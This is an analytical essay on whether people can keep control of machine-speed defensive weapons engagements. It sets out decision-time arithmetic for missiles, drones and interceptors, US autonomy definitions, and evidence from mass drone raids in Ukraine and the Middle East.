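# Whether Human Control Is Possible in Machine-Speed Engagements

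## The question and how an engagement unfolds

In a machine-speed engagement, a weapon system detects a target, identifies it and fires faster than a person can deliberate over the shot. Most such engagements are defensive, with computers doing some or all of the work of stopping missiles, rockets, shells or drones that approach a ship, a base or a city. Armed forces have relied on such defences for decades. Whether and how people still control what these systems do is disputed in weapons policy and military ethics.

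An engagement is the firing of a weapon at a particular target, including all the steps from detection to impact. Much of the dispute is about what a person can do at each step.

### From detection to damage assessment

The American destroyer USS Spruance shot down four anti-ship cruise missiles and twelve drones on a deployment to the Middle East in 2026, as Bahtic reported in *US Navy destroyer downs 12 drones, 4 missiles in Middle East* (2026). The hypothetical engagement described here is typical but simplified. One sea-skimming missile is approaching a destroyer of the same class as the Spruance off a hostile coast.

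A sea-skimming missile flies a few metres above the water, so the curve of the earth hides it from the ship's radar for most of its flight. Detection comes when the radar picks up an echo that its software does not discard as a wave, a bird or a squall, or when a receiver on the ship detects the radar in the missile's nose. Nobody on board makes a decision at this moment, but the crew has already influenced detection through how they set up the radar and where the captain put the ship.

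In the next step, tracking, the computer links successive echoes into a single object with a position, course and speed. It then predicts where the object will be some seconds later, so that an interceptor can fly to meet it. Operators can delete a track they think is false, but software does the routine work.

Identification is the step that requires the most judgment, and little is left to judge once everyone agrees that a track is a hostile missile heading for the ship. The ship sends out a coded radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically. The crew and the computer also use the object's height, speed, heading and radio emissions to identify it, and a sailor can accept or overrule the software's proposed label. USS Carney, another American destroyer, faced missiles that the Houthi movement fired from Yemen in 2023 and 2024. Its crew had seconds to settle questions such as "Is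 it inbound?", according to the military news site Task & Purpose.

Then someone or something decides to fire. On an American warship, that person is usually the tactical action officer, a watch officer to whom the captain delegates the authority to release weapons. The decision includes whether to use a long-range missile, a short-range missile, a gun, or a decoy. The system may hold fire until the officer approves (consent) or fire unless the officer stops it in time (veto). It may also act on advance authorization, given before any target appeared. In Navy Times' *Inside the USS Carney's harrowing and unprecedented deployment*, the ship's commander, Jeremy Robertson, said the whole process took "nine to 20 seconds" against ballistic missiles.

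Launch is mechanical. Operators can do less after that, though with some interceptors they can still abort the engagement by cutting the guidance signal or ordering the missile to self-destruct. They cannot recall cannon rounds once fired. At interception, the warhead usually explodes near the target to destroy it with fragments.

Damage assessment determines whether the track has broken up, fallen or kept coming. If it is still coming, the crew or the computer must decide whether to shoot again and with what, so part of the sequence repeats with less time. The last resort is a gun at very short range. In January 2024 a Houthi missile came within a nautical mile of USS Gravely before the ship's Phalanx cannon destroyed it (Ziezulewicz, *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely*, 2024).

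Engineers divide this sequence differently. *An Introduction to SSDS Concepts and Development* (Whitely, 2001) groups the work of a ship's self-defence system into three functions: detect, control and engage. A US Navy textbook on the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) website lists six tasks. These differences hardly matter for the question of control. A battery that guards a town against rockets also goes through much the same steps as the destroyer. A person may intervene at identification, at the decision to fire, sometimes during the interceptor's flight, and when the result comes in. People choose the system's settings before any of this begins.

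### Speed and number

Lack of time is the usual reason for leaving a person out of these steps, but writers on the subject often conflate several different pressures by calling them all "speed."

The weapon's speed and the distance at which the defence first detects it determine how long the ship has until impact. A slow drone that appears from behind a headland two kilometres away can leave less time than a ballistic missile that radar has tracked since launch.

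Decision speed is how quickly the defender's crew and computers turn a detection into an order, and it can be slow even when the sensors are quick. The National Academies' *C4ISR for Future Naval Strike Groups* (2006), a study of naval command networks, notes that the cycle includes passing information around the force and deciding what to do with it, as well as detecting the threat. Armed forces also want fast decisions when no weapon is approaching them. Global Issues' *AI on track to 'crowd out' human decision-making in warfare* (2026) reports an October 2026 warning from Robin Geiss, who heads the United Nations' disarmament research institute, that AI was "on track to crowding out human decision-making" in war. It also describes a shrinking interval between identifying a target and striking it. The attacker in such a strike has some choice about the pace, whereas the destroyer's crew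 has almost none.

The time available for each decision also depends on how many decisions must be made at once. Task & Purpose mentions twelve attack drones and two cruise missiles that the Houthis fired over ten hours. If they were evenly spaced, one would come every forty-three minutes, and officers could discuss each one. If all fourteen arrived within a minute, the crew would have about four seconds for each. A saturation attack, which uses more weapons at once than the defence can handle one by one, can therefore overwhelm human judgement even if none of the weapons is fast.

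### Who selects the target

*Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, bases the official US definitions on target selection. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention ...". A semi-autonomous system is meant to fire only at "individual targets or specific target groups that have been selected by an operator". Operator-supervised systems are a kind of autonomous system designed to give operators "the ability to intervene and terminate engagements" before the damage becomes unacceptable.

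Autonomous and semi-autonomous systems differ less than the terms suggest. A semi-autonomous system may find, track, identify and rank targets, time the shot and steer the missile to its target, so long as an operator chooses what to hit. The operator must choose particular targets. Under the directive, a specific target group can be one flight of enemy aircraft but not a model of aircraft.

By this standard, the destroyer's system is working semi-autonomously if the tactical action officer points to one track and orders the system to shoot it down, even though software did nearly everything else. If the officer instead switches on a mode that fires at anything low, fast and inbound, the system is autonomous, because the officer has named only a class of targets and the computer picks the individual ones. It remains autonomous even if the officer watches the screen throughout, ready to stop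 it. The directive allows for systems with both modes. It also treats speed and number as distinct, since its exemption for certain defensive systems covers "time-critical or saturation attacks".

So the label depends partly on how people operate the equipment. In a July 2026 Just Security article, *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Noah Tan gives the example of the Altius, an attack drone made by the American company Anduril. The drone can carry out a whole mission while an operator only watches, but according to a 2023 interview with Anduril's chief executive, an operator still made the final decision on each target. Tan also finds the limits of "specific target group" unclear. A commander might send a swarm of drones against a particular tank formation, and the tanks might scatter before the drones arrive. The directive does not settle whether the swarm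 may then hunt the tanks one at a time based on the commander's original choice.

Public debate mostly talks about the "loop", the cycle from finding a target to firing at it, a term the directive avoids. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) matches the loop terms to the directive's: a human is "in the loop" of a semi-autonomous system, "on the loop" of an operator-supervised one, and "out of the loop" of a fully autonomous one. The match is rough, because a human "in the loop" can't always intervene until the end. A homing missile that nobody can call back after launch still counts as semi-autonomous because a person chose its target. An essay on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education website, objects to the phrase "out of the loop", arguing that people always set a weapon's parameters and switch it on. It proposes "human-starts-the-loop" as a better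 name.

These definitions may change. In a memorandum of 5 June 2026, the president ordered the Pentagon to rewrite the directive, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Just Security gives the deadline as 90 days. In early December 2026, the 2023 text was still the latest public edition.

### The argument that control is impossible

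Someone who doubts that people control machine-speed engagements can argue as follows.

1. Some engagements leave less time than a considered human judgement takes.
2. Human control requires a human judgement on each engagement.
3. So these engagements are not under human control.
4. Forgoing them means being hit.

The conclusion in line 3 follows if "judgement" means the same thing in both premises, a considered judgement about the particular target, made during the engagement. If the second premise requires only a snap judgement, or one made the day before, the conclusion does not follow. Without line 4, which states the harm of doing without the systems, a navy could accept the conclusion and switch them off. That harm arises only where missiles can reach the ship, but as Whitely pointed out, the US Navy's plan for coastal waters puts ships within range of missiles from aircraft, submarines,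 other ships and the shore.

Some people reply that the premise about time is false for most engagements. The essay on The Cove concedes that people are too slow against a volley of fast missiles, but says that drone strike operators have "minutes to hours" to decide, and argues for a human in the loop in all such cases. Even a warship's crew with only seconds to respond may have known for days that missiles were likely. People can also dispute what counts as a considered decision. According to Navy Times, Robertson told reporters that answering ballistic missiles so quickly took full confidence in Carney's tactical action officers and watch team as well as in its systems. That sounds like people making decisions very fast. Doubters will say that a drilled response is not deliberation, in which case the disagreement is as much about what judgement is as about how many seconds the crew had.

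Others accept the premise about time but reject the demand for a judgement on each engagement. US policy leans this way. The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which the Congressional Research Service explains as human involvement in the broader decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, rather than manual control of it. Annett and Giordano (Breaking Defense, 2026) go further and argue that approval of the individual strike is the wrong place to look for control, because algorithms may already have positioned forces and ranked targets by then, leaving the person who approves the strike with few real options. They are concerned more with planning and attack than with missile defence, but they also conclude that human choices have to enter earlier.

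The same idea appears in H.R. 9729, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, which would make every use of force with autonomous systems subject to human command responsibility. For intentionally lethal uses, the bill calls for "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop". The "or" leaves open how directly the person must be involved in the decision to fire. Small Wars Journal's *Human Judgment at Machine Speed* (2026) welcomes the question the bill raises and adds that the answer "cannot be reduced to who clicks last".

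Governments have not agreed on a standard that would decide whether human control requires a judgement on each engagement. A second essay on The Cove collects the competing wordings. Britain uses "appropriate human oversight" and NATO "appropriate levels of judgment and care", while forty-two states called in September 2025 for "meaningful human control". The answer depends a good deal on which phrase one starts from and how one reads it.

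A different response is to accept the conclusion and confine such systems narrowly. Doubts about supervision are part of the case for accepting it. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), holds that "on the loop" oversight breaks down in realistic conditions. Operators tend to trust a machine's output uncritically, and this automation bias gets stronger when they have less time. Elsewhere ARI describes an officer who authorizes a strike under such pressure as being in the loop "in name only". Human Rights Watch (2023) judged the directive an inadequate response to the ethical and legal concerns that autonomous weapons raise.

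In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) argues that where autonomous weapons should be used depends on the surroundings, and speed plays little part in the reasoning. In 2009 Ramos led a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan. Radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all pointed to the same spot, Ramos gave the order to fire, and the shots wounded two Rangers. Ramos concludes from this that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, over open ocean or in structured airspace, where there is little to confuse a sensor, but have no place in close combat on the ground.

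Geiss suggested another boundary, between people and materiel targets such as missiles, drones and vehicles, when he asked journalists, "Are we going to let machines target and kill human beings?" A missile over open sea is on the permitted side of both boundaries, provided that the system has identified it correctly.

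## How much time a human has to decide

The argument that human control is impossible starts from a claim about time that can largely be tested with arithmetic. The decision budget, the number of seconds left for human judgement, is the warning time minus the time needed to detect, track, launch and intercept. If a person can judge the target within that budget, the system can hold fire until someone approves; otherwise, the attack will hit while the system waits for approval.

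### Working out the budget

Take the destroyer and the sea-skimming missile again. The warning begins at the radar horizon, the distance at which the missile comes into the radar's line of sight. RF Cafe's *Radar Horizon / Line of Sight* reproduces the usual rule of thumb from an electronic warfare handbook. It treats the earth's radius as a third larger than it is, because the atmosphere bends radar waves slightly downwards. With heights in metres and the horizon H in kilometres, the rule is:

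H = 4.12 × (√antenna height + √missile height)

An antenna 25 metres above the water and a missile at 5 metres give 4.12 × (5 + 2.24), or about 29.8 km.

The budget ends at the last moment when a launch is still useful. Suppose the interceptor must meet the missile at least a distance Rₘᵢₙ from the ship, since fragments of a missile destroyed any closer might still hit it. If the interceptor flies at speed vᵢ, it takes Rₘᵢₙ/vᵢ seconds to get there. The missile, at speed vₘ, covers vₘ × Rₘᵢₙ/vᵢ in the same time. So at launch the missile can be no closer than:

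R = Rₘᵢₙ × (1 + vₘ/vᵢ)

The decision budget is the time the missile takes to fly from the horizon to R, less the overhead t that the equipment needs for detection, tracking and launch:

Budget = (H − R)/vₘ − t

Let Rₘᵢₙ be 2 km, the interceptor's speed 900 metres per second and the overhead 12 seconds. A missile flying at 290 metres per second, a little under the speed of sound, reaches R (2.6 km) about 94 seconds after it crosses the horizon, which leaves 82 seconds for a decision. At 850 metres per second, R is 3.9 km and the missile reaches it in about 30 seconds, which leaves 18 seconds. The second missile is about three times as fast but leaves less than a quarter of the decision time, because the overhead stays the same.

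These figures are optimistic for the defence because they assume that the radar detects the missile the instant it clears the horizon and that the interceptor reaches full speed at once. The 12 seconds is also an assumption, though Boord and Hoffman use a similar 10 seconds in their examples in *Missile Defense Problem*. In those examples, a radar detects a missile 56 km away and a ship responds with an interceptor that flies at the speed of sound. The two meet 26 km from the ship if the missile flies at the same speed, and 11 km from it if the missile is three times as fast.

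Interceptors sometimes miss, so a careful captain wants time for a second shot. If the crew waits to see whether the first shot worked, the first interception has to happen far enough away to leave time for damage assessment and another launch. If those two steps take 5 seconds in total, the first launch against the slower missile must come when the missile is 5.4 km away, and the time to decide falls from 82 seconds to 72. Against the faster missile, the first launch must come at 15.8 km, and the time to decide falls from 18 seconds to about 4.

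The crew can instead fire the second interceptor without waiting to see whether the first one hits. In Boord and Hoffman's example of the faster missile, an interceptor that leaves 5 seconds after the first arrives only 1.2 seconds after it. That gives the ship another chance of a hit, but nobody has time to check the first result before the second interceptor arrives, and the ship may use two interceptors where one would have been enough.

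### From grenades to hypersonic gliders

Other weapons leave very different amounts of time to decide. The figures here for short-range weapons are illustrative because they use round-number speeds and ignore air resistance.

A rocket-propelled grenade that averages 200 metres per second covers 100 metres in half a second. A mortar bomb takes longer because it follows a high arc. Fired at 200 metres per second and an angle of 60 degrees, it lands 3.5 km away after 35 seconds. A bomb fired at the same angle at a target 1 km away lands after 19 seconds. A short-range rocket launched at 45 degrees takes about 32 seconds to travel 5 km and 64 seconds to travel 20 km. If the radar detects the launch immediately, the equipment has the same 12 seconds of overhead as the destroyer's, and the interceptor needs 3 seconds to fly, a human has between 4 and 20 seconds to decide on the mortar bomb and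 between 17 and 49 seconds to decide on the rocket.

Ballistic missiles have longer flights. By the same simple calculation, one with a range of 300 km is in the air for about four minutes. An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) would take about 40 minutes to fly from North Korea to Boston, according to the American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025). For 20 to 30 of those minutes, the warhead coasts through space in the midcourse phase. The terminal phase, after the warhead re-enters the atmosphere, lasts about 30 seconds, according to Lamb's *The Golden Dome Proposal* (2026). The decision need not be hurried, since the defender may have been tracking the missile for half an hour by then. The nine to 20 seconds reported by USS Carney's commander suggest that a ship facing shorter-range missiles can have much less time to decide than the whole flight.

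A hypersonic glide vehicle separates from a rocket, then glides and manoeuvres at more than five times the speed of sound. Despite its speed, it can leave more time to decide than a sea-skimming missile because it flies high, where radar can detect it from farther away. At an altitude of 30 km, it is above the destroyer's radar horizon from more than 700 km away, though a ship's radar probably could not detect so small an object at that distance. This example therefore assumes detection at 300 km, a glider speed of 1,700 metres per second, and an interceptor that flies at 1,500 metres per second and must meet the glider at least 20 km from the ship. With the same overhead, an officer has about 140 seconds, compared with 18 for the supersonic sea-skimmer, which is half as fast as the glider.

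The glider would leave as little time as that sea-skimmer only if the radar did not detect it until it was about 95 km away. This could happen, particularly if the glider came in lower. The glider can also manoeuvre, so the crew may have two minutes and still not know what it will hit.

Small drones are much slower than the supersonic missile, but a ship may detect them at much shorter range. A drone that appears from behind a headland 2 km away at 50 metres per second takes 40 seconds to reach the ship. If a gun has to hit it at least 500 metres out, the formula gives the crew 17 seconds, almost the same as for the missile. If radar detects the drone at 5 km, the crew has 77 seconds.

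### Boost-phase interception

Space-based boost-phase interceptors would leave almost no time for a human decision. They must hit a ballistic missile while its engines are still burning, before it releases its warhead. In January 2025 President Trump ordered a missile defence programme, now called Golden Dome, that was to include such interceptors. Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026), in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, consider them a poor choice because they are expensive and easy to circumvent.

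The American Physical Society calculated the timing for two North Korean ICBMs. One of them, the Hwasong-18, burns solid fuel, and its engines run for only about 170 seconds. Sensors would need about 30 seconds to detect the launch and the system another 15 to calculate where to send an interceptor, so the defence could not usefully fire until 45 seconds after launch. To protect the whole continental United States, the interceptor would have to arrive within 145 seconds of launch.

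The interceptor's flight would typically take up all 100 seconds, leaving no time for a decision. It would start 500 km or more from the point of interception, and covering 500 km at 5 km per second takes 100 seconds, even ignoring the time it needs to accelerate. For a launch from north-central North Korea towards Boston, the study found no safe place on land, at sea or in the air from which such an interceptor could arrive in time, even with no decision time.

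The liquid-fuelled Hwasong-15 burns longer. The defence could fire at 65 seconds and would have until 260 seconds to hit it. Even so, allowing 30 seconds for a decision would mean basing the interceptor about 120 km closer to the missile's path, where the defender may have no safe place for it.

Interceptors in orbit do not need a base near North Korea, but each is within reach of a launch site only briefly, so the defender needs many. Against a single Hwasong-18, the study estimates at least 1,600 if they fire almost automatically and at least 3,600 if the system allows 30 seconds for a decision. The number more than doubles because the delay shrinks the radius of the circle each interceptor can cover by about a third, which reduces the area by more than half. The study's prices work out at $20–33 million per interceptor, so the extra 2,000 would cost $40–65 billion. According to the study,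 cheaper commercial launches might cut such costs by a factor of ten or more if the Pentagon could use them.

Lamb, who chaired the study, expects the defence to need at least those 30 seconds just to establish that the rocket is an ICBM on an attack trajectory, leaving none of that time to decide whether to shoot. In *The "Golden Dome"* (2026), a conference abstract, Lamb warns that such a system would need a lot of automation and would be more likely to fire by mistake.

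### How quickly people decide

The fastest human response is a simple reaction. Woods, Wyma and colleagues (2015), in *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time*, had 1,469 people press a button whenever a bull's-eye appeared on a screen. Their average reaction time was 231 milliseconds, or 213 after subtracting equipment delays. The participants didn't have to identify anything or choose between responses. A sailor might hit a "fire" button almost that quickly when a light came on, without knowing anything about the target.

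A person takes seconds to identify an object as hostile or non-hostile. In *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams* (Kaza, Le Ny and Mahajan, 2025), participants made this judgment about objects on a simulated radar screen, using a rule the researchers supplied. They handled 8 to 13 objects in two minutes, or one every 9 to 15 seconds, and still made errors under time pressure.

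Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point seven or ten seconds to identify aircraft. The cadets then received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. They were less likely than a comparable sample of the public to trust the algorithm too much or too little. This result is mildly encouraging for hurried decisions made with a computer's help, but the researchers chose the time limits, so the experiment doesn't show how long a sound identification takes.

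People take longer when they have to make sense of an unfamiliar situation. In *Police Perfection* (2020), 96 police officers worked through ten difficult scenarios, some of them military. On average they took 22 seconds to understand a scenario and another 14 to decide what to do. The slowest officers took more than a minute and a half on each stage.

Computers work much faster than people. The software in *Data-Fusion-Based Algorithm for Assessing Threat Levels of Low-Altitude and Slow-Speed Small Targets* (2025) took about 13 milliseconds to rank eight small aerial targets by the danger they posed.

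None of these experiments measured a warship's crew under attack. A crew has rehearsed its decisions and has usually identified most of the surrounding traffic beforehand, so it should be quicker than a police officer meeting a new scenario. But it may also be tired or frightened. The nine to 20 seconds that Carney's commander gave is close to the pace on the simulated radar screen. As a rough guide, someone with less than about 10 seconds can do little more than approve what the computer proposes. With 10 to 35 seconds, a trained officer can apply a familiar rule to a target. With longer, the officer can start to ask whether the rule fits.

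### Gaining and losing time

The ship's 30 km of warning depends mostly on the height of its radar. A radar on an aircraft at 7,500 metres has a line of sight of about 366 km to the same sea-skimmer. The National Academies' *Naval Forces' Capability for Theater Missile Defense* (2001) judged the US Navy's defences against some advanced anti-ship missiles near coasts marginal or poor, and called for elevated sensors and interceptors that could reach beyond the horizon.

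The navy has since acquired both. According to Warrior Maven's *US Navy Aegis Radar Destroys Low Flying Cruise Missile With SM-2 Interceptor*, a system in service since 2015 lets a Hawkeye radar plane or an F-35 fighter pass a missile's track to a ship, which can fire before its own radar sees the target. If the aircraft finds the 850-metres-per-second missile 150 km from the ship, the officer has 160 seconds to decide instead of 18. Tracks from another ship or a coastal radar closer to the launch point also give the officer more time. Even if a ship's interceptors cannot reach past the horizon, early warning lets the officer identify the object before it comes into range.

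This only works if the aircraft is in the air, looking in the right direction and able to get its data through. A distant track may also be too vague to identify, in which case some of the extra time is spent waiting for better information.

A faster interceptor adds little time to decide on a first shot. Even a laser, whose beam arrives almost instantly, would only reduce R from 3.9 km to 2 km, adding about 2 seconds to the budget against the supersonic missile. It would make more difference to a second shot, raising the budget from 4 seconds to about 16, not counting the time the beam must stay on the target to damage it.

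An attacker can reduce the time a human has to decide by making a missile harder to detect. The radar echo from a missile weakens with the fourth power of its distance, so a design that returns a sixteenth of the echo can halve the range at which the radar detects it. If the destroyer first detects the missile at 15 km, a human has 31 seconds to decide for the subsonic missile and 1 second for the supersonic one. Boord and Hoffman describe how jamming, rain and echoes from land or sea can also hide a missile. Radar software removes much of the clutter from rain, land and sea by filtering out slow-moving objects, which works better for detecting missiles than slower drones.

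Humans have no time to decide in some engagements, but not in all. How much time they have sometimes depends on what equipment the defender has bought and where it has put it. A navy that sends a destroyer close to a hostile coast without airborne radar has already given up minutes of warning by the time anyone fires.

### Where consent is feasible

The table applies the rough guide to the cases above, one incoming weapon at a time. "Marginal" means a trained officer could apply a rehearsed rule but could not investigate anything unusual.

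| Weapon and assumed case | Time left for a decision | Consent |
|---|---|---|
| Rocket-propelled grenade from 100 m | None | Impossible |
| Solid-fuelled ICBM in boost phase | None, or 30 s with thousands more interceptors in orbit | Impossible, or marginal at great cost |
| Mortar bomb from 1–3.5 km | 4–20 s | Impossible to marginal |
| Supersonic sea-skimmer | 18 s, or 4 s if the crew wants a second shot | Marginal to impossible |
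| Small drone detected at 2 km | 17 s | Marginal |
| Short-range rocket from 5–20 km | 17–49 s | Marginal to feasible |
| Small drone detected at 5 km | 77 s | Feasible |
| Subsonic sea-skimmer | 82 s, or 72 s with a second shot | Feasible |
| Hypersonic glide vehicle detected at 300 km | About 140 s | Feasible |
| ICBM in midcourse | Many minutes | Feasible |

The boundaries are approximate, and a different overhead or detection range would move several rows across them. The rows at the extremes are more certain. No plausible improvement in sensors would give a soldier time to approve the interception of a grenade fired from 100 metres away, while an officer with more than a minute to consider a subsonic missile has time to approve or refuse.

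*Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?* (Cowen and Williams, 2021) recommends that systems ask for consent wherever they can, except when the time to react is close to zero, because operators who must approve each action stay more alert than those who only step in when something looks wrong. On these figures, the exception covers grenades, nearby mortars, boost-phase interception and some supersonic missiles. It does not cover a lone subsonic missile or a drone that radar detects in good time, so a navy that wants to fire at those without human approval needs another reason, such as many arriving at once.

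## Attacks by many weapons at once

An officer has more than a minute to decide about a single small drone that radar detects 5 km away, but only about two seconds for each drone if forty arrive together.

### Dividing the decision budget

If m operators share the work, each has t seconds for decisions, and each decision takes s seconds, they can make at most mt/s decisions together.

At 50 metres per second, the forty drones take 100 seconds to fly 5 km. If detection, launch and the interceptor's flight take 20 of those seconds, 80 remain for human decisions. An operator who needs 8 seconds to check a track and approve the shot can handle ten drones in that time, so it takes four operators to handle all forty. This assumes that the operators make no errors, never check the same drone twice and never need a second shot.

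A real crew would need more people. Eight seconds is slightly quicker than the 9 to 15 seconds per object in the simulated radar task that Kaza and colleagues ran. At 12 seconds per decision, an operator can handle only six drones, so the raid needs seven operators. Misses also add decisions. *Unpacking Iran's Drone Campaign in the Gulf*, by the think tank CSIS, reports that Ukrainian officials put the success rate of their interceptor drones, small aircraft that hunt other drones, at more than 60%. If 60% of shots hit and each miss requires a new decision, forty drones take about 67 decisions, which requires seven operators even at 8 seconds per decision.

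The spacing of the drones matters as much as their number. If the forty drones appear over five minutes, the defence has 380 seconds between the first detection and the last useful decision, and one operator could in principle consider 47 drones in that time. Six hundred drones spread evenly over an eight-hour night would arrive at a rate of one every 48 seconds.

The formula fails when a single decision takes longer than the time available. If operators have 6 seconds and a decision takes 8, adding more operators doesn't help, because they can't divide one decision between them. Only earlier warning or a decision made in advance helps in that case.

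### Salvos, raids and swarms

How weapons arrive affects what a person can do about them, though journalists often call any large group of drones a swarm. In a salvo, the attacker times several weapons to arrive within seconds or a few minutes of each other, and the operators must divide the little time they have among all of them. A mass raid may involve hundreds of weapons, but they arrive over hours and by different routes. Defenders can have long quiet spells and then face more targets over one district than they can handle.

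In a coordinated swarm, the drones exchange data and adjust to one another. If the defence shoots down a drone heading for a transformer, another may turn towards the transformer, and the operator's judgement about which drone is most dangerous may no longer be correct. Most of the long-range drones in the raids described below follow routes programmed before launch, so these are mass raids, sometimes containing salvos, rather than coordinated swarms.

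Automation would not solve every problem a swarm creates. *Critical Infrastructure Defense Against Aerial Swarms Under Sensing Uncertainty* (2026) describes 5,000 simulated runs in which software assigned defenders to attackers with no human delay. The defence neutralised 99.9% of the attackers with perfect sensing but 85.6% when detection was uncertain.

### Raids in Ukraine, the Red Sea and the Gulf

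Russia's main weapon in these raids is the Shahed, a one-way attack drone of Iranian design. CSIS's *Drone Saturation* puts launches at about 130 a week before September 2024 and about 1,100 a week at the peak six months later. The Konrad Adenauer Foundation, a German political foundation, counted 15 nights in 2025 with more than 500 drones. By June 2026, the largest attacks combined over 600 drones with over 50 missiles in one night, according to Kyiv Dialogue's *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol. XVIII*. Ukraine also launches large raids. Moscow reported 1,336 Ukrainian drones in one night, according to ABC News' *Ukraine fires 1,336 drones into Russia in one of war's largest attacks* (2026).

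In the summer of 2026, the defence stopped a larger share of drones on the heaviest nights, which suggests that number alone does not defeat it. Kyiv Dialogue gives an average of 90.1% for June, but 93–96% for the major attacks of 15 June, 2 July and 6 July. The comparison probably overstates how well the defence handles large attacks, because the heaviest attacks concentrated on Kyiv, while lighter ones were spread across regions with thinner protection. Even at 93–96%, 24 to 42 drones out of 600 get through. The attack of 2 July, which also included missiles, killed 30 people in Kyiv.

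The record for 2025 is less clear. Russia launched far more drones than before, and Ukraine's interception rate fell from 98% in February to as low as 80% in October, by the Konrad Adenauer Foundation's count. But monthly launches had peaked in July, so the rate was lowest when the number of drones was already falling.

Speed hurt the defence more in the second half of 2026. Russia launched about 350 jet-powered drones in June and 1,500 in July (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026, *A war of drones*), and about 2,800 in August (UNITED24 Media, *Russia Increases Jet-Powered Drone Attacks on Ukraine Eightfold*). Anatolii Khrapchynskyi, a Ukrainian air force reserve officer, told reporters that mobile gun crews used to have around a minute to detect and engage a Shahed, but have about six seconds against a jet-powered drone. In October the defence stopped 89% of conventional Shaheds but 66%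 of jet-powered ones (Armed Forces of Ukraine, *Ukrainian air defence neutralised over 4,800 russian Shahed drones in October*). By the last week of November it was shooting down 77% of the jet-powered drones (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week*).

Figures from one month help separate the effect of speed from that of number. Russia sent 4,951 strike drones that month, fewer than in any other month since August 2025 except January, yet Ukraine's interception rate was 86.6%, the third-lowest of the year. Euromaidan Press' *Russia is firing more missiles and drones than Ukraine can stop* (2026) attributes this partly to jet-powered drones.

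The Houthis' attacks in the Red Sea were much smaller. In one of the largest, on 9 January 2024, they launched 18 drones, two anti-ship cruise missiles and a ballistic missile. US Central Command reported that four American and British warships, along with fighters from an aircraft carrier, shot down all 21. Even without the fighters, the ships would have had to shoot down about five weapons each, which would take one officer about 40 seconds at 8 seconds per decision.

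Iran attacked on a larger scale after the United States and Israel began their air war against it on 28 February 2026. CSIS counts 867 drones and 339 missiles in the opening wave against the Gulf states, which it dates to 1 March, though the total probably includes the day before. After that, Iran fired between 190 and 392 weapons a day. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) had detected 1,422 drones by 8 March and intercepted 1,342 (94%), according to Breaking Defense's *UAE fights off outsized share of Iranian attacks* (2026). Qatar faced only 39 drones in the first days of the war and intercepted 24 (62%), according to official figures that Reuters (2026) compiled. Analysts consulted by Breaking Defense blamed the drones' low and changeable flight, the loss of early-warning radars and the rationing of interceptor missiles for the drones that got through, and none mentioned operators running out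 of time to decide.

### Counter-drone systems and their operators

In Ukraine, operators have spent more time flying the interceptor than deciding to use it. A pilot handles one interception at a time and spends most of it finding and following a small target against the sky, according to DroneXL (2026), a trade site that drew on a New York Times report. In the worked example, a pilot who steers an interceptor all the way to its target is unlikely to finish even one engagement in 80 seconds. Ukrainian makers have therefore automated the flight first.

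SkyFall's P1-SUN, which costs about $1,000, still needs a pilot to fly it towards the Shahed. Once the Shahed is clearly visible on screen, the pilot tells the software to follow it, lets go of the controls, and then presses a button for the final strike. MaXon Systems has automated more of the process. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence says in *Next-generation interceptors* that the technology automates 95% of the interception cycle, leaving the operator to select a target and give the command to engage. UNITED24 Media reports that the operator can also cancel the attack at any moment, so the arrangement combines consent with a veto. MaXon's interceptor made its first confirmed combat interceptions in June 2026.

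This kind of automation lets one person engage more targets while still making the decision to fire. If approval takes 8 seconds and the interceptor then flies itself, the operator in the example can engage ten drones instead of one.

SkyFall says it is testing interceptors that launch automatically when radar detects an attack. RBC-Ukraine's *В Україні показали роботу першого повністю автономного перехоплювача дронів* reports that in July 2026 the developers of another Ukrainian interceptor, LITAVR, presented it as fully autonomous, able to take off and chase a target by itself. Company officials and commanders still stress that a human confirms the kill, but DroneXL describes that confirmation as "an ethical choice rather than a technical requirement".

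Automatic gun turrets use cameras or radar to aim faster than a gunner could. The American company Allen Control Systems said in 2024 that its Bullfrog turret could fire on its own but was set to wait for an operator's approval. Lasers, such as Israel's Iron Beam, cost little per shot but must hold the beam on one drone until the drone fails. If that takes five seconds, one laser can destroy at most 16 drones in the 80 seconds available, while one operator can approve ten. A second operator would allow all 16 to be approved without changing the rule of consent.

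High-power microwave weapons damage electronics across an area of sky. In a British trial in 2025, soldiers used a truck-mounted radio-frequency weapon against groups of drones, and the American company Epirus reported that its Leonidas weapon had disabled 49 drones at once. The operator chooses where to aim and when to fire, so the number of drones in the beam hardly affects how long the decision takes. However, these weapons have a short range, about 1 km for the British one, which a drone flying at 50 metres per second crosses in 20 seconds. The beam can also disable friendly drones.

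### Whether saturation forces automatic fire

Defence Blog's *Ukraine crosses new line* calls the problem of mass drone attacks "arithmetic" because an operator can engage only so many targets a minute, and an attacker can send more. However high that limit is, an enemy with enough drones can exceed it. If a person must approve every shot, the excess drones get through, so on this argument the defender must let the system fire by itself.

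An opinion essay in The Cipher Brief, mainly about cyber defence and target lists, raises the same doubts as ARI about consent under such pressure. It adds that a reviewer who cannot check the machine's work slows the system down without making it safer. The essay recommends either narrowing the system's task until review is possible or admitting that the decision is autonomous and designing the controls for that.

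The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion holds only if every drone requires its own decision, the defender cannot add operators, and the defender runs out of human capacity to make decisions before it runs out of interceptors. Defenders can change some of these conditions.

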